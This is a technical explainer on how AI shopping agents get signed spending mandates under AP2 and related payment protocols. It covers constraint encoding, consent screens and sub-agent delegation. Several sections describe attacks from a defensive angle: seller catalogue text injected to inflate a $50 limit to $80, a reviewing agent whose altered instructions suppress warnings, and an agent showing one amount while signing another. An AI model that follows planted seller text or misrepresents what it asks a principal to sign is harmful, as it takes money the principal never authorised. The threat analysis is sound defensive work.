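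Firms can also combine the schemes. According to Cloudflare, Mastercard's Agent Pay recognises agents using the same web-signature method as Visa's protocol. Fourez announced plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa wants its protocol to complement ACP, although the first specifications apply only to Visa's own network.

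### Standards work at the FIDO Alliance and EMVCo

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance announced that two of its working groups would develop standards for AI agents. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent as starting points.

The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group is working on how people delegate actions to agents and how services can tell an agent's actions from the user's. Its chairs are from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs are from Amazon, Google and Okta, an identity management company.

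Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the Payments Technical Working Group, which is writing the specifications for purchases by agents. Mastercard was already describing its work with the group in September 2025, on a credential that would confirm the amount, seller and product in a payment, though some coverage, including PPC Land (2026), presented this group as new too.

OpenAI and Visa therefore help lead the work, but the announcement doesn't list ACP or Visa's protocol among the initial contributions. It assigns AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the payments group, although AP2's documentation says standardisation is expected to continue in both groups. The alliance promised progress reports but, as PPC Land noted, gave no timetable for draft specifications. Developers who build on AP2 v0.2 or Verifiable Intent v0.1 should expect the formats to change.

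Around the end of August 2026, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for payment cards, asked for comments on a separate draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), sellers, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do, and the framework would give them a way to access it. This access could matter as much as the format of the mandate, because a bank that receives only an amount and a seller's name can't compare the purchase with the principal's conditions, even if the principal signed them.

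PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises sellers not to wait for a single winning scheme, since there probably won't be one. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make the protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026), but translating a mandate from one scheme to another risks losing some of its terms. A system that converted an AP2 mandate into an ACP token could preserve the $1,000 limit but not the ticket conditions, because the token has no field for them.

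### What is in live use

AI agents already make purchases. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. He also cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200. The largest transaction count is for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web resources such as data. Jiang and colleagues cite x402's figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. None of these figures shows how many purchases involved a signed record of the principal's conditions.

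Established payment firms support ACP: Adyen, Checkout.com and Worldpay all publish instructions for its tokens. This shows that the tokens are available to sellers, but not how many sellers use them. Some of this support is also partial. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* documentation restricts the tokens to guest card payments and excludes 3DS, the step in which a bank can ask the cardholder to confirm an online purchase. That step could have been a useful second check on an agent's purchase.

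AP2 was less mature in August 2026, when *Beyond the Mandate* reported that no complete public deployment was available to test. Its experiments used a purpose-built system instead. Google has published working code samples, and Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* describes how sellers on Google's wider shopping protocol can add mandates as an optional extension. If the seller and the shopping platform both support the extension, it becomes active and the seller must refuse any order that lacks a Checkout Mandate. Otherwise the order can go through without a mandate, so a principal who wants this protection needs a wallet that refuses to pay without one.

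## Turning a request into conditions that software can check

An open mandate protects the principal only through its constraints, the testable conditions that the shopping agent drafts and the principal signs. AP2 v0.2 defines ten types of constraint, and some ordinary wishes don't fit any of them.

### What AP2 can express

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page defines two constraints, one on sellers and one on goods. The Payment Mandate has eight more, five of which matter most here.

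| Constraint | Mandate | What the software tests |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sellers | Checkout | Whether the seller is on the list |
| Line items | Checkout | Whether the basket holds the required number of each kind of item and nothing else |
| Permitted payees | Payment | Whether the firm receiving the money is on the list |
| Amount range | Payment | Whether the payment is in the right currency and within the limits |
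| Budget | Payment | Whether this payment and all earlier ones under the mandate stay within a total |
| Recurrence | Payment | Whether enough time has passed since the last payment, and whether the agent has used up its allowed number |
| Execution date | Payment | Whether the payment falls within a range of dates |

The other three limit which card or account the agent may use, limit which firm may initiate a bank payment, and tie the Payment Mandate to its Checkout Mandate. An open Payment Mandate in AP2 can also include any field from the closed one, such as an exact amount. The closed mandate must then repeat that value unchanged.

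A purchase has to satisfy every constraint in the mandate, which makes alternatives awkward to express. A principal might pay $1,000 for floor seats but only $600 for balcony seats, and AP2 can't express that in one mandate, because the line-items constraint has no price field and the amount range doesn't refer to items. The principal could sign a separate pair of mandates for each case, but the agent would then hold two valid authorisations and might use both.

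The budget and recurrence constraints are meant for repeat purchases. Suppose a principal wants coffee every month for a year, at no more than $40 per order and $400 in total. Once the agent has spent $370, a $35 order fails the budget test even though it is under the $40 limit. A verifier can test most constraints from the mandate and the basket alone, but for these two it also needs a record of earlier payments.

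The recurrence rule is also loosely worded. AP2 requires the maximum number of occurrences to be greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". If a verifier counts only past payments, a limit of twelve still passes the check after twelve payments, and the principal gets a thirteenth delivery.

### Matching a basket to a list of items

Each entry in a line-items constraint describes one thing the principal wants. It has a quantity and a list of acceptable products, identified by codes that will usually be the seller's own stock codes. In AP2's example, one entry is for one pair of shoes, and its list contains a red style and a blue style. Another is for one pair of socks, and its list contains a single product.

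Two baskets pass: red shoes with the socks, and blue shoes with the socks. A basket with only the two pairs of shoes fails, although each pair is acceptable, because nothing in it fills the sock entry. Shoes or socks alone also fail. A correct basket would fail if the seller added a tin of polish, because every item has to count towards some entry.

A program could check this example by going through the entries in order, but that method can fail when two entries accept the same item. Suppose one entry accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the basket has one pair of each colour. A simple checker might match the red pair to the first entry, find no red pair left for the second, and reject a correct basket.

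AP2 therefore suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity:

1. Link a starting point to each entry, with a capacity equal to the quantity the entry requires.
2. Link each entry to every product in the basket that it accepts, with no limit.
3. Link each product to an end point, with a capacity equal to the number of that product in the basket.

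The basket passes if the largest possible flow equals both the total quantity in the mandate and the total quantity in the basket. The first equality means nothing is missing from the basket, and the second means it contains nothing extra. In the overlapping example, the calculation assigns the blue pair to the first entry and the red pair to the second, giving a flow of two.

The rule requires exact quantities, so a principal can't ask for "up to six". It also requires everything to be in one order. AP2 notes that later constraints could allow split orders, but that their designers would have to prevent duplicate purchases.

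The rule compares only product codes. Each acceptable product also has a title to help the principal understand the mandate. If the agent pairs the title "Floor, rows 1–10" with the code for a balcony seat, the balcony seat passes the check.

### Encoding the concert request

Here is how the concert request from the 2025 specification might look under version 0.2.

| Part of the request | Constraint | Value |
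|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Line items | Quantity of 2 |
| The July show in Las Vegas | Line items | The seller's codes for tickets to that show |
| From this merchant | Permitted sellers and permitted payees | That merchant |
| A budget of $1,000 | Amount range | Maximum of 100000 US cents |
| As soon as they go on sale | None | |
| As close to the main stage as possible | None | |

Two of the rows are easy to get wrong. An agent might enter "July" as the execution date, but that field controls when the payment happens, not when the band plays. If the tickets go on sale in March, the agent can't pay for them until July, when they may be sold out. AP2 has no constraint for the date or place of an event, so only the product code distinguishes the Las Vegas show from the rest of the tour. If the agent lists the wrong code, the mandate authorises the wrong concert.

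The word "budget" is also misleading, because AP2's budget constraint is for repeat purchases. An agent that used it here, together with a recurrence constraint that allows purchases on demand, could buy two tickets for $450 and then two more for $450. Each order would contain two tickets and the total would be under $1,000.

The amount range limits the whole payment, so a maximum of 100000 cents means $1,000 for both tickets, including fees. Two $480 seats with a $25 booking fee each come to $1,010 and fail the check, even if the principal was thinking only of the ticket prices.

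"Your budget is $1000" more naturally means the total for both tickets, but it could mean $1,000 per ticket, and the software has to choose one reading. None of AP2's constraints limits the price of a single item, so under the per-ticket reading the agent has to set the maximum at $2,000. That would also permit one ticket at $1,700 and another at $300. The signed record contains only the chosen maximum and doesn't show that the request was ambiguous.

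It is less clear whether the two seats will be together. Suppose the mandate asks for two tickets and accepts blocks 101 and 102. The flow calculation passes a basket with one ticket in each block. But AP2's description of the acceptable-items field says that "one and only one" of the listed items must be present, which seems to rule this out. Two developers could read the same page and build verifiers that give different results. Even if both tickets must be in block 101, they might be twenty rows apart, unless the seller has a separate code for adjacent pairs.

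The existing constraint types can't express an instruction to buy tickets "as soon as they go on sale." The mandate's expiry time sets a deadline, but a verifier receives only the purchase the agent eventually presents, so it can't determine whether the agent could have bought the tickets an hour earlier.

### Preferences and limits

A constraint determines whether a basket is acceptable, whereas "as close as possible" ranks the acceptable baskets. Suppose a mandate accepts tickets in two blocks, and a pair near the stage costs $960 while a pair at the back costs $980. Both pairs satisfy the mandate, so a verifier has no grounds to reject the second, even though the principal would pay $20 more for worse seats.

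A new constraint could set a maximum distance from the stage if sellers published the distance for each seat. The "as possible" part is harder to check because it depends on which other seats were available at that moment, and the signed checkout lists only what is in the basket. A verifier would need a trustworthy record of the seats the agent passed over. The obvious source is the seller, but it may prefer to sell some seats before others.

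In 2025, AP2 v0.1 dealt with this by sending the wording to the seller, which could bring the principal back or sell the cheapest suitable tickets. A returning principal could pick one of the seating options, which led to a Cart Mandate, or answer further questions, with the answers going into a revised Intent Mandate. The cheapest tickets would often be the furthest from the stage, so the seller could fill the order while ignoring the principal's only stated preference. The specification let the seller decide whether to bring the principal back, and the seller would weigh completed sales against returns and unhappy customers.

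Sending the wording can also reveal the principal's budget. A seller that reads "up to $1,000" has little reason to offer the same seats for $800. AP2's 2025 sample agent avoided this. It had instructions, reproduced in ArthurChiao's *An Illustrated Guide to AP2 (Agent Payment Protocol)* (2025), to leave any price guidance out of the Intent Mandate and use that guidance only to filter the products it recommended. This hid the price ceiling from the seller but also left it out of the signed record. In the demonstration run, the mandate described an "espresso coffee maker", and the seller's agent returned machines at $89.99, $249.00 and $599.99. The buyer was present to choose, but an agent buying alone could have bought any of the three under that description.

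In March 2026, project contributor ravyg (2026) proposed an optional spending limit in *feat(types): add budget field to IntentMandate*. The April redesign instead put the limit in the open Payment Mandate. The open Checkout Mandate, which the seller checks, contains no price limit.

In 2026, the solution for seating is to list acceptable product codes before signing. The agent might list only the three blocks nearest the stage, so the $980 pair at the back would fail. A program can enforce this list, and the seller no longer has to interpret a sentence. But the list replaces the preference with a cutoff. AP2 ignores the order of the list, so the third-best block passes as easily as the best. If all three blocks sell out, the agent can't buy seats in the fourth, even if the principal would have accepted them.

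The list also depends on the seller's catalogue. The codes have to be specific enough and exist before the tickets go on sale. If one code covers every $490 ticket in the arena, no list can separate the near seats from the far ones. If the seller releases extra rows in front of the stage on the day of the event, those rows may have codes that aren't on the list.

The 2026 approach seems better for a purchase made when the principal is absent, because the 2025 approach relied on the seller's goodwill exactly where the seller's interests might differ from the buyer's. An agent could also approximate a ranking with two pairs of mandates. The first pair would cover the nearest blocks and expire after the first hour of the sale, and the second would be wider and meant for later. A hostile agent could defeat this by waiting out the first hour or by using both pairs.

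### Numbers without clear units

Software can misread numbers as well as words. The schema for AP2's amount range requires a whole number in the currency's minor unit, so $1,000 becomes 100000. AP2's example of this constraint instead has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollar amounts. The longer sample mandate in the same documentation follows the schema, with 20000 for a limit of $200.

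The budget constraint is even less clear because its maximum is a "number" with no unit, and the example is 1000.00. The confusing examples may follow version 0.1 of AP2, which wrote prices as decimal dollars, such as 120.0.

A mix-up between dollars and cents changes the limit by a factor of 100. If the agent writes 1000 to mean dollars and the verifier reads cents, the limit becomes $10 and the ticket purchase fails, but no money is lost. If the agent correctly writes 100000 cents and the verifier's developer has copied the example and expects dollars, the limit becomes $100,000. The verifier would then approve the $1,080 basket that the mandate is supposed to stop.

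The budget constraint has no stated unit, so it can defensibly be read as dollars or cents. Payment amounts in closed mandates are in cents, so a $990 purchase appears as 99000. A verifier that compares this directly with a budget of 1000.00 would refuse the first purchase. Until the specification defines the unit, firms that exchange mandates need to agree on one. Verifiers could also reject any amount range with a decimal fraction, which would catch a value like 100.50 but not 1000.

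Quantities have a similar problem when goods are sold by weight. In an August 2026 version of the checkout format from UCP (Google's Universal Commerce Protocol), a buyer requests 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners, which the format writes as 275 with a separate field for the unit and number of decimal places. The seller works in kilograms and changes the line to 125, meaning 1.25 kg. AP2's line-items constraint has a whole-number quantity and no field for a unit, so a mandate that requires 275 wouldn't match a basket with 125, although the weight is practically the same.

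The rule for permitted sellers requires the seller to appear on a list but doesn't specify which field has to match. The schema requires an identifier for each seller, but the example contains only names and websites. A verifier that compares only names could accept an impostor with the same name as a permitted seller.

### Conditions the principal never stated

AP2 makes the list of constraints optional, so an open mandate can be valid without any. If nobody lists permitted sellers, whether by choice or by oversight, the mandate doesn't restrict the seller. But if the mandate includes a constraint that a verifier doesn't recognise, the verifier must treat it as failed, which blocks the purchase.

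In ArthurChiao's demonstration of the 2025 version, the Intent Mandate had empty lists of sellers and product codes, and the sample agent's instructions were to display unspecified fields as "Any". Under version 0.2, a list of permitted sellers with no revealed entries makes the constraint fail. A developer who still uses an empty list to mean any seller would block every purchase. Developers now allow any seller by leaving the constraint out.

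The shopping agent may also guess at missing constraints instead of asking. *Beyond the Mandate* lists this as a threat in which the mandate ends up broader than the principal wanted. AP2's 2025 sample agent was told to ask clarifying questions one at a time, but it was also allowed to make "reasonable assumptions" at first, because the principal would see the result. This relies on the principal noticing a wrong guess or a missing line. Showing "Any" instead of leaving the line out helps, because people are more likely to question a word they can see.

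If an agent has to guess what the principal wants, a narrow guess is usually safer than a broad one. An agent that wrongly assumes the principal wants only floor seats will, at worst, buy no tickets, but if it wrongly assumes that any seat will do, the principal finds out after paying.

A seller can exploit these gaps. In one attack from *Beyond the Mandate*, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The seller's quote tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The software that turns the quote into constraints sets a maximum of 8000 cents and omits the payee constraint because the quote has no payee.

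A second agent is supposed to compare the mandate with the request and flag any mismatch. An earlier change to its instructions lets it accept differences that the context appears to justify, so it gives no warning. The user approves, and the seller charges $80 for the same camera. The attack works only if all of these failures occur together, and the demonstration doesn't show how often that would happen.

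The proposed defences include two rules for encoding. Text from a seller can supply a price or a fee but must never raise the principal's ceiling or remove a restriction. The rule for when to go back to the principal should be in ordinary code, so that changing a model's instructions can't weaken it. Both rules seem worth adopting even without an attacker, because an honest seller's quote can also lack a field.

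### Why no list of terms is complete

Even a careful agent and a patient principal would leave some conditions out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics and law of contracts to explain a similar problem in specifying goals for AI systems. They argue that it is routinely impossible to write a complete contract, one that settles what each party should do in every possible situation. In their example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

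Several of their reasons apply to the concert tickets:

- People don't think of everything. The headline act might fall ill, with the support band playing the whole show under the same product code.
- Drafting takes effort, and few people would go through an arena's seating plan to exclude every seat with a poor view.
- Some conditions are impossible to verify at a reasonable cost, such as whether the sound is good in row 12.
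- A party may keep quiet on purpose. A seller that knows a pillar blocks the view from block 102 has a reason not to suggest a condition about pillars.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom fill the gaps. They imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Like the worker, a friend who goes to buy two concert tickets knows without being told that the seats should be together.

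A verifier under AP2 has to use deterministic code, so it can't draw on this kind of common sense. The shopping agent's language model may well infer that two people going to a concert want to sit together, but AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Unwritten terms therefore help the principal only when the agent behaves well, because the verifier can't check them.

AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint type by giving it a unique name, a schema and an exact method of evaluation. A group of ticket sellers could define "adjacent seats" once for every principal to use, which would remove most of the drafting work. New constraint types don't help with events nobody has imagined or facts nobody can verify. As with Verifiable Intent, a new condition also blocks purchases from sellers whose software doesn't support it yet, so a principal who adds one as a precaution could miss the tickets.

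A stronger reply is that a mandate can be incomplete, capping the loss and leaving the rest to judgement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. A principal shopping for a sofa could sign a mandate with a price ceiling and a list of shops, and let the agent come back with options. This works less well for tickets that sell out in minutes, so the principal has to decide in advance whether poor seats would be worse than none and list the acceptable tickets accordingly.

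## Getting the principal's informed signature

The shopping agent drafts the mandate, and the principal reads the draft on the trusted surface just before signing. This is the principal's best chance to catch a misunderstanding, because verifiers then hold the purchase to the signed text, including any mistakes in it. Whether the principal notices "$1,000 per ticket" depends on the wording on the screen and how closely they read it.

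### What the trusted surface has to do

The trusted surface displays the draft, gets the principal's consent and creates the signed mandates. Under AP2, it could be part of the shopping app that runs only conventional code, a separate wallet or bank app, or the principal's phone platform or browser.

Developers' choices of wording and layout matter because a mandate contains data meant for software. The ceiling for the concert tickets appears as 100000, and AP2's sample mandate identifies a pair of trainers as "supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0". A fixed template can turn the number into "at most $1,000 for the whole order, including fees". A principal who meant $1,000 per ticket would probably notice the mismatch.

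Product codes are harder to display safely. The readable title beside each code comes from the agent's draft, so a screen that displays the draft accurately will still show a false title if the agent supplied one. The trusted surface could look up each code in the seller's catalogue, but AP2 doesn't require this.

A missing condition is harder still to spot. The surface can show that the mandate has no limit on sellers, because AP2 has a constraint for that, but it can't show that the wish for seats near the stage is missing, because AP2 has no such constraint and the surface has no record of the wish. The principal would be more likely to notice if the screen also showed their original request, word for word. That is fairly easy when the trusted surface is part of the app where the principal typed the request. A separate wallet would normally receive the text through the agent, which could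 alter it.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

The seller and the credential provider receive a signature but never see the principal's screen, so they have to rely on someone's assurance that the principal saw the mandate and agreed to it. AP2 has two models for providing that assurance.

In the user credential model, the principal's wallet signs the mandate. The verifier trusts the credential's outside issuer, such as a bank, to ensure that the wallet signs only after the principal consents. The verifier doesn't need to know the firm behind the agent, so one credential works with many agents.

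In the trusted agent provider model, the firm that provides the agent signs with its own key, so nobody has to issue a credential first. The firm has to keep that key away from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own drafts, and verifiers could not tell.

| | User credential | Trusted agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the principal's consent | The outside issuer | The firm that provides the agent |
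| Who displays the mandate | The wallet or other software that holds the credential | The same firm |
| What each verifier must decide | Which issuers to trust | Which agent firms to trust |
| What a thief could do with the signing key | Sign as one principal | Sign on behalf of any of the firm's customers |

The user credential gives better evidence because the firm whose agent wrote the draft doesn't vouch for the customer's approval. That firm may have a reason to insist that the customer agreed to a wrong draft. The provider model is easier to launch because it works for customers without a credential. A firm can also combine the two by issuing user credentials itself, but the verifier is then trusting the same firm again.

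### How a buyer approves $80 for a $50 camera

The camera attack in *Beyond the Mandate* succeeds even though the screen hides nothing. The buyer wanted to pay at most $50, but the seller's misleading catalogue text and price quote led to a draft mandate that allows $80 and doesn't restrict who receives the money. A second agent should have flagged both changes but accepted the seller's claim that checkout may need some headroom.

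The trusted surface then presents the purchase as one camera expected to cost $50. It also displays the $80 ceiling and the unrestricted payee, but describes them as headroom for checkout. The buyer finds this plausible, is reassured by the lack of a warning, and approves. When the seller charges $80, verifiers have no grounds to refuse because the charge is within the signed limit.

*Beyond the Mandate* proposes four rules for the trusted surface:

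- Show the exact maximum, here $80, instead of a general "amount range".
- Say so when the mandate has no restriction on the payee.
- Refuse a maximum above the buyer's limit, or a missing payee restriction that the buyer hasn't explicitly authorised.
- Sign only the exact data on display.

The first two rules help a buyer who reads the screen. The third is more valuable because it also protects a buyer who doesn't, but it works only if the trusted surface has the buyer's actual limit of $50. If that figure comes from the shopping agent, a hostile agent can report it as $80. A safer design would have the buyer type the maximum into the trusted surface before the agent requests any quotes. The surface could then reject the $80 draft automatically, however convincing the seller's explanation was.

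### When the screen and the signature differ

A trusted surface that displayed only the $50 price but signed the $80 limit would have a different fault, one that the principal couldn't catch by reading carefully. *Beyond the Mandate* describes several ways that what the device signs can differ from what the principal sees, and each needs its own defence.

| Fault | Possible defence |
|---|---|
| The summary on the screen doesn't match the fields in the mandate. | Generate the summary from the mandate itself. |
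| The basket or a constraint changes after the principal has read it. | Sign only the data on display. |
| The agent reveals one value to the trusted surface, and later reveals a different signed value to the verifier. | Refuse to sign any digest unless the agent supplies the value behind it. |
| An attacker takes over the consent screen and shows a decoy while the device signs another mandate. | Have the phone or browser protect the consent screen from other software. |

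One of AP2's examples leaves room for the first fault. An agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of a Holland Lop rabbit and sends it two objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, including a total of "USD 150.00", and the other contains the mandates, with an amount of 15000 cents. The figures agree, but the agent supplied both, and the example doesn't show the wallet comparing them. A hostile agent could leave $150 on the screen and put 45000 cents in the mandate. According to AP2, the trusted surface displays the mandate's content, so a careful developer would build the screen from the second object, but one who copied the example might not.

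*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes the same weakness in approval systems more generally. The user taps "approve" on their own phone, but they are approving only the agent's description of the action. The paper proposes a gateway that converts the agent's request into a standard record and generates the approval card from it. The user's phone signs the record's digest with a passkey, a signing key stored on the phone, and the gateway carries out only the action in the stored record. Because the agent no longer writes the card, it can't describe one action and have the user sign another. A false product title could still get through if the gateway copied it from the agent's request.

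*Beyond the Mandate* rates eight threats as high risk. They include planting misleading text for the agent to read, which scores 7.2 out of 10, but none of these display faults. This ranking partly reflects the scoring method, which gives half the weight to features of AI agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability. But it also seems right in practice, because a seller can easily write misleading catalogue text, while most of the display faults require a badly built or compromised trusted surface.

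### Whether people read what they approve

The largest test so far comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

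These figures may overstate how careless shoppers would be. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, and a price is easier to read than a computer command. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session is the more relevant finding for purchases, since an agent that asks about every small order will prompt the shopper many times.

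The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. AP2 bars language models from the trusted surface, but a model could review the draft beforehand and add warnings. This carries a risk, since the buyer in the camera case took the second agent's silence to mean that the mandate was safe. A screen could reduce that risk by never presenting the absence of a warning as approval.

People may also review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Anthropic found that its users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. An open mandate resembles a plan because the principal reviews it once, before the agent acts. But people reject plans for many reasons, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they notice more errors in plans than in permission prompts.

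What the screen shows also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
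|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points with an interval that included zero. The much larger improvement over the short description supports showing the principal's own limit beside the agent's request, but the study can't separate the effects of the restriction and the log because the third screen added both. For the camera, a statement of the overall effect might be "The agent can spend up to $80 and pay anyone. You asked for a limit of $50."

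Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests. More information also took longer to read, and people who face too many prompts may stop reading them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, and 80 of these involved automatic approval. Some users had switched the prompts off because one session could produce hundreds.

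### Many small approvals or one broad limit

A principal can approve each purchase separately or sign one open mandate that covers many. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested similar choices on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another saw only the actions that a model had flagged. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

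The group asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while the group with standing rules blocked about 40%. This is weak evidence against deciding in advance, because participants who set rules mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 on spending, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval.

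Two of the unrequested actions were small purchases. When prompted, 35% of those who approved every action agreed to buy $12 of travel insurance, as did 50% of those with model review and 61% of those with standing rules. For a $25 airport lounge pass, the figures were 32%, 39% and 61%. The 61% figures cover only people whose rule sent the purchase back to them, and we can't tell from Yan's design why they agreed more often. No real money was at stake.

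An open mandate is more specific than Yan's rules and has no "ask" setting. A mandate for an airport ride would rule out a basket that also contained insurance, because AP2's line-items constraint allows no extras. The principal would never see the $12 offer that many participants accepted. Yan's results therefore seem to support precise mandates signed in advance rather than prompts, although the study didn't test such mandates.

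If the principal signs only once, an error in the mandate affects every purchase made under it. Suppose a mandate covers a monthly coffee order capped at $40, with a total budget of $400. A principal who overlooks the wrong product code could receive the wrong coffee all year. Approving each order would give them a chance to catch the mistake every month.

But individual approvals have no overall ceiling. When the principal approves a final basket in person, AP2's verifiers check the signature on that purchase and don't need an earlier limit to compare it with. Suppose a tired principal stops only 5% of bad orders, the rate in Anthropic's longest sessions. Of twenty bad $40 orders, about nineteen would go through, costing $760. The $400 budget would cap the losses at that amount even if the principal never checked another order.

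The better choice depends on the purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) lists four considerations for whether an agent should buy without asking again: how much evidence it has about the product, whether the purchase is reversible, how the price compares with what the user normally pays, and whether any claimed urgency is credible. Routine coffee orders do well on most of these, so one mandate with a tight budget makes sense. Nonrefundable tickets for $990 would normally justify asking again, but they may sell out before the principal answers, so the principal has to read the mandate carefully before the sale opens.

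A wallet could also learn from past decisions. Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves the same recipient, the system could propose a standing rule for that recipient, which the user would confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving. A wallet that automatically raised spending limits after enough approvals could therefore treat inattention as permission. Requiring a new signature for every increase would be safer.

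Long-lived mandates also need supervision after signing. AP2 recommends notifying the principal even about autonomous purchases, and recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates. This leaves the list of permissions with the shopping agent, which is the least trusted party in AP2. A separate wallet would be a better place for the list, but AP2 leaves that option out of scope.

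The wallet's own copy of each mandate would also help when an agent asks to exceed a spending limit. Suppose the principal has signed a $1,000 limit and the agent finds two good seats for $1,080. The open mandate doesn't cover them, but the agent can ask the principal to approve the basket in person. AP2 doesn't require the new mandate to refer to the old one, so unless the wallet has kept a copy and displays the $1,000 limit beside the new price, the principal sees an ordinary request for $1,080 and has to remember the limit.

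## Handing authority to a second agent

A shopping agent may pass parts of a job to other agents, some of which have to pay for things themselves. Suppose the principal already has a mandate for the concert tickets and gives an agent another $600 for the rest of the trip. That agent, the coordinator, asks one sub-agent to book a coach, another a prepaid dinner and a third a hotel room. Subdelegation is when an agent passes some or all of its authority to another agent. AP2's 2026 specification says that delegation between shopping agents is conceptually possible but outside its scope. Its rules for checking mandates still determine much of how subdelegation would work.

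### How a sub-agent can take part in a purchase

The principal's open mandate names the coordinator's key, so a sub-agent that receives only a copy of the mandate can't use it. The coordinator could do one of the following:

- let the sub-agent find a basket, then sign the purchase itself
- give the sub-agent its private key
- sign a further open mandate that names the sub-agent's own key.

AP2 already allows a coordinator to sign for baskets that sub-agents have found. *Beyond the Mandate* describes shopping agents that each look like a single agent to sellers and wallets but consist of separate sub-agents for monitoring, purchasing and consent. A compromised sub-agent can still mislead the others, but every purchase is signed with one key, and conventional code can check each basket before it is signed.

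Sharing the coordinator's private key with the sub-agent is a bad idea. Verifiers would accept the sub-agent's signatures as the coordinator's, so nobody could later establish which agent made a purchase. The coordinator also couldn't withdraw the sub-agent's access without abandoning its own key.

A further mandate gives the sub-agent its own authority. This is useful if another firm runs the sub-agent, or if the sub-agent has to buy while the coordinator is offline.

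### Why an added mandate can only narrow the authority

The principal's mandate, the coordinator's mandate for the sub-agent and the sub-agent's closed mandate form a chain. Under AP2's general rules, a verifier handles such a chain as follows:

1. It checks the signature on the principal's mandate, then checks each later mandate with the key named in the one before.
2. It confirms that any value fixed in an open mandate, such as an exact amount, is unchanged in the closed mandate.
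3. It tests the purchase against every constraint in every open mandate, and refuses if any constraint fails or is unfamiliar.

Suppose the principal's limit is $600 and the coordinator's mandate limits the hotel sub-agent to $200. A $260 room is within the principal's limit but over the coordinator's, so the verifier refuses it. If the coordinator had set the limit at $2,000 instead, a $700 room would still exceed the principal's limit. The verifier accepts only purchases that both mandates permit, so the coordinator's mandate can't authorize anything the principal's doesn't.

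Selective disclosure also lets the coordinator shorten a list. If the principal allows three hotels, the coordinator can give a sub-agent the data that reveals only one name, so the sub-agent can't use the other two.

The payment limit still applies when the coordinator delegates the shopping to a sub-agent. AP2 accepts any order whose chain includes the open Checkout Mandate that the Payment Mandate refers to, so the principal doesn't have to sign the limit again for each sub-agent.

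This works only if the verifier checks the whole chain. A verifier that read only the coordinator's $2,000 mandate would accept the $700 room. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a draft for a different format, requires the verifier to check every link and reject the chain if any link grants more authority than the one before it.

*AgentCap* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, likewise treats a request for wider authority as malformed. AP2 would keep the $2,000 mandate valid but ignore anything above the coordinator's $600 limit. Rejecting the mandate seems better, because a coordinator that tries to grant more authority than it holds has either made a mistake or been attacked, and somebody should find out.

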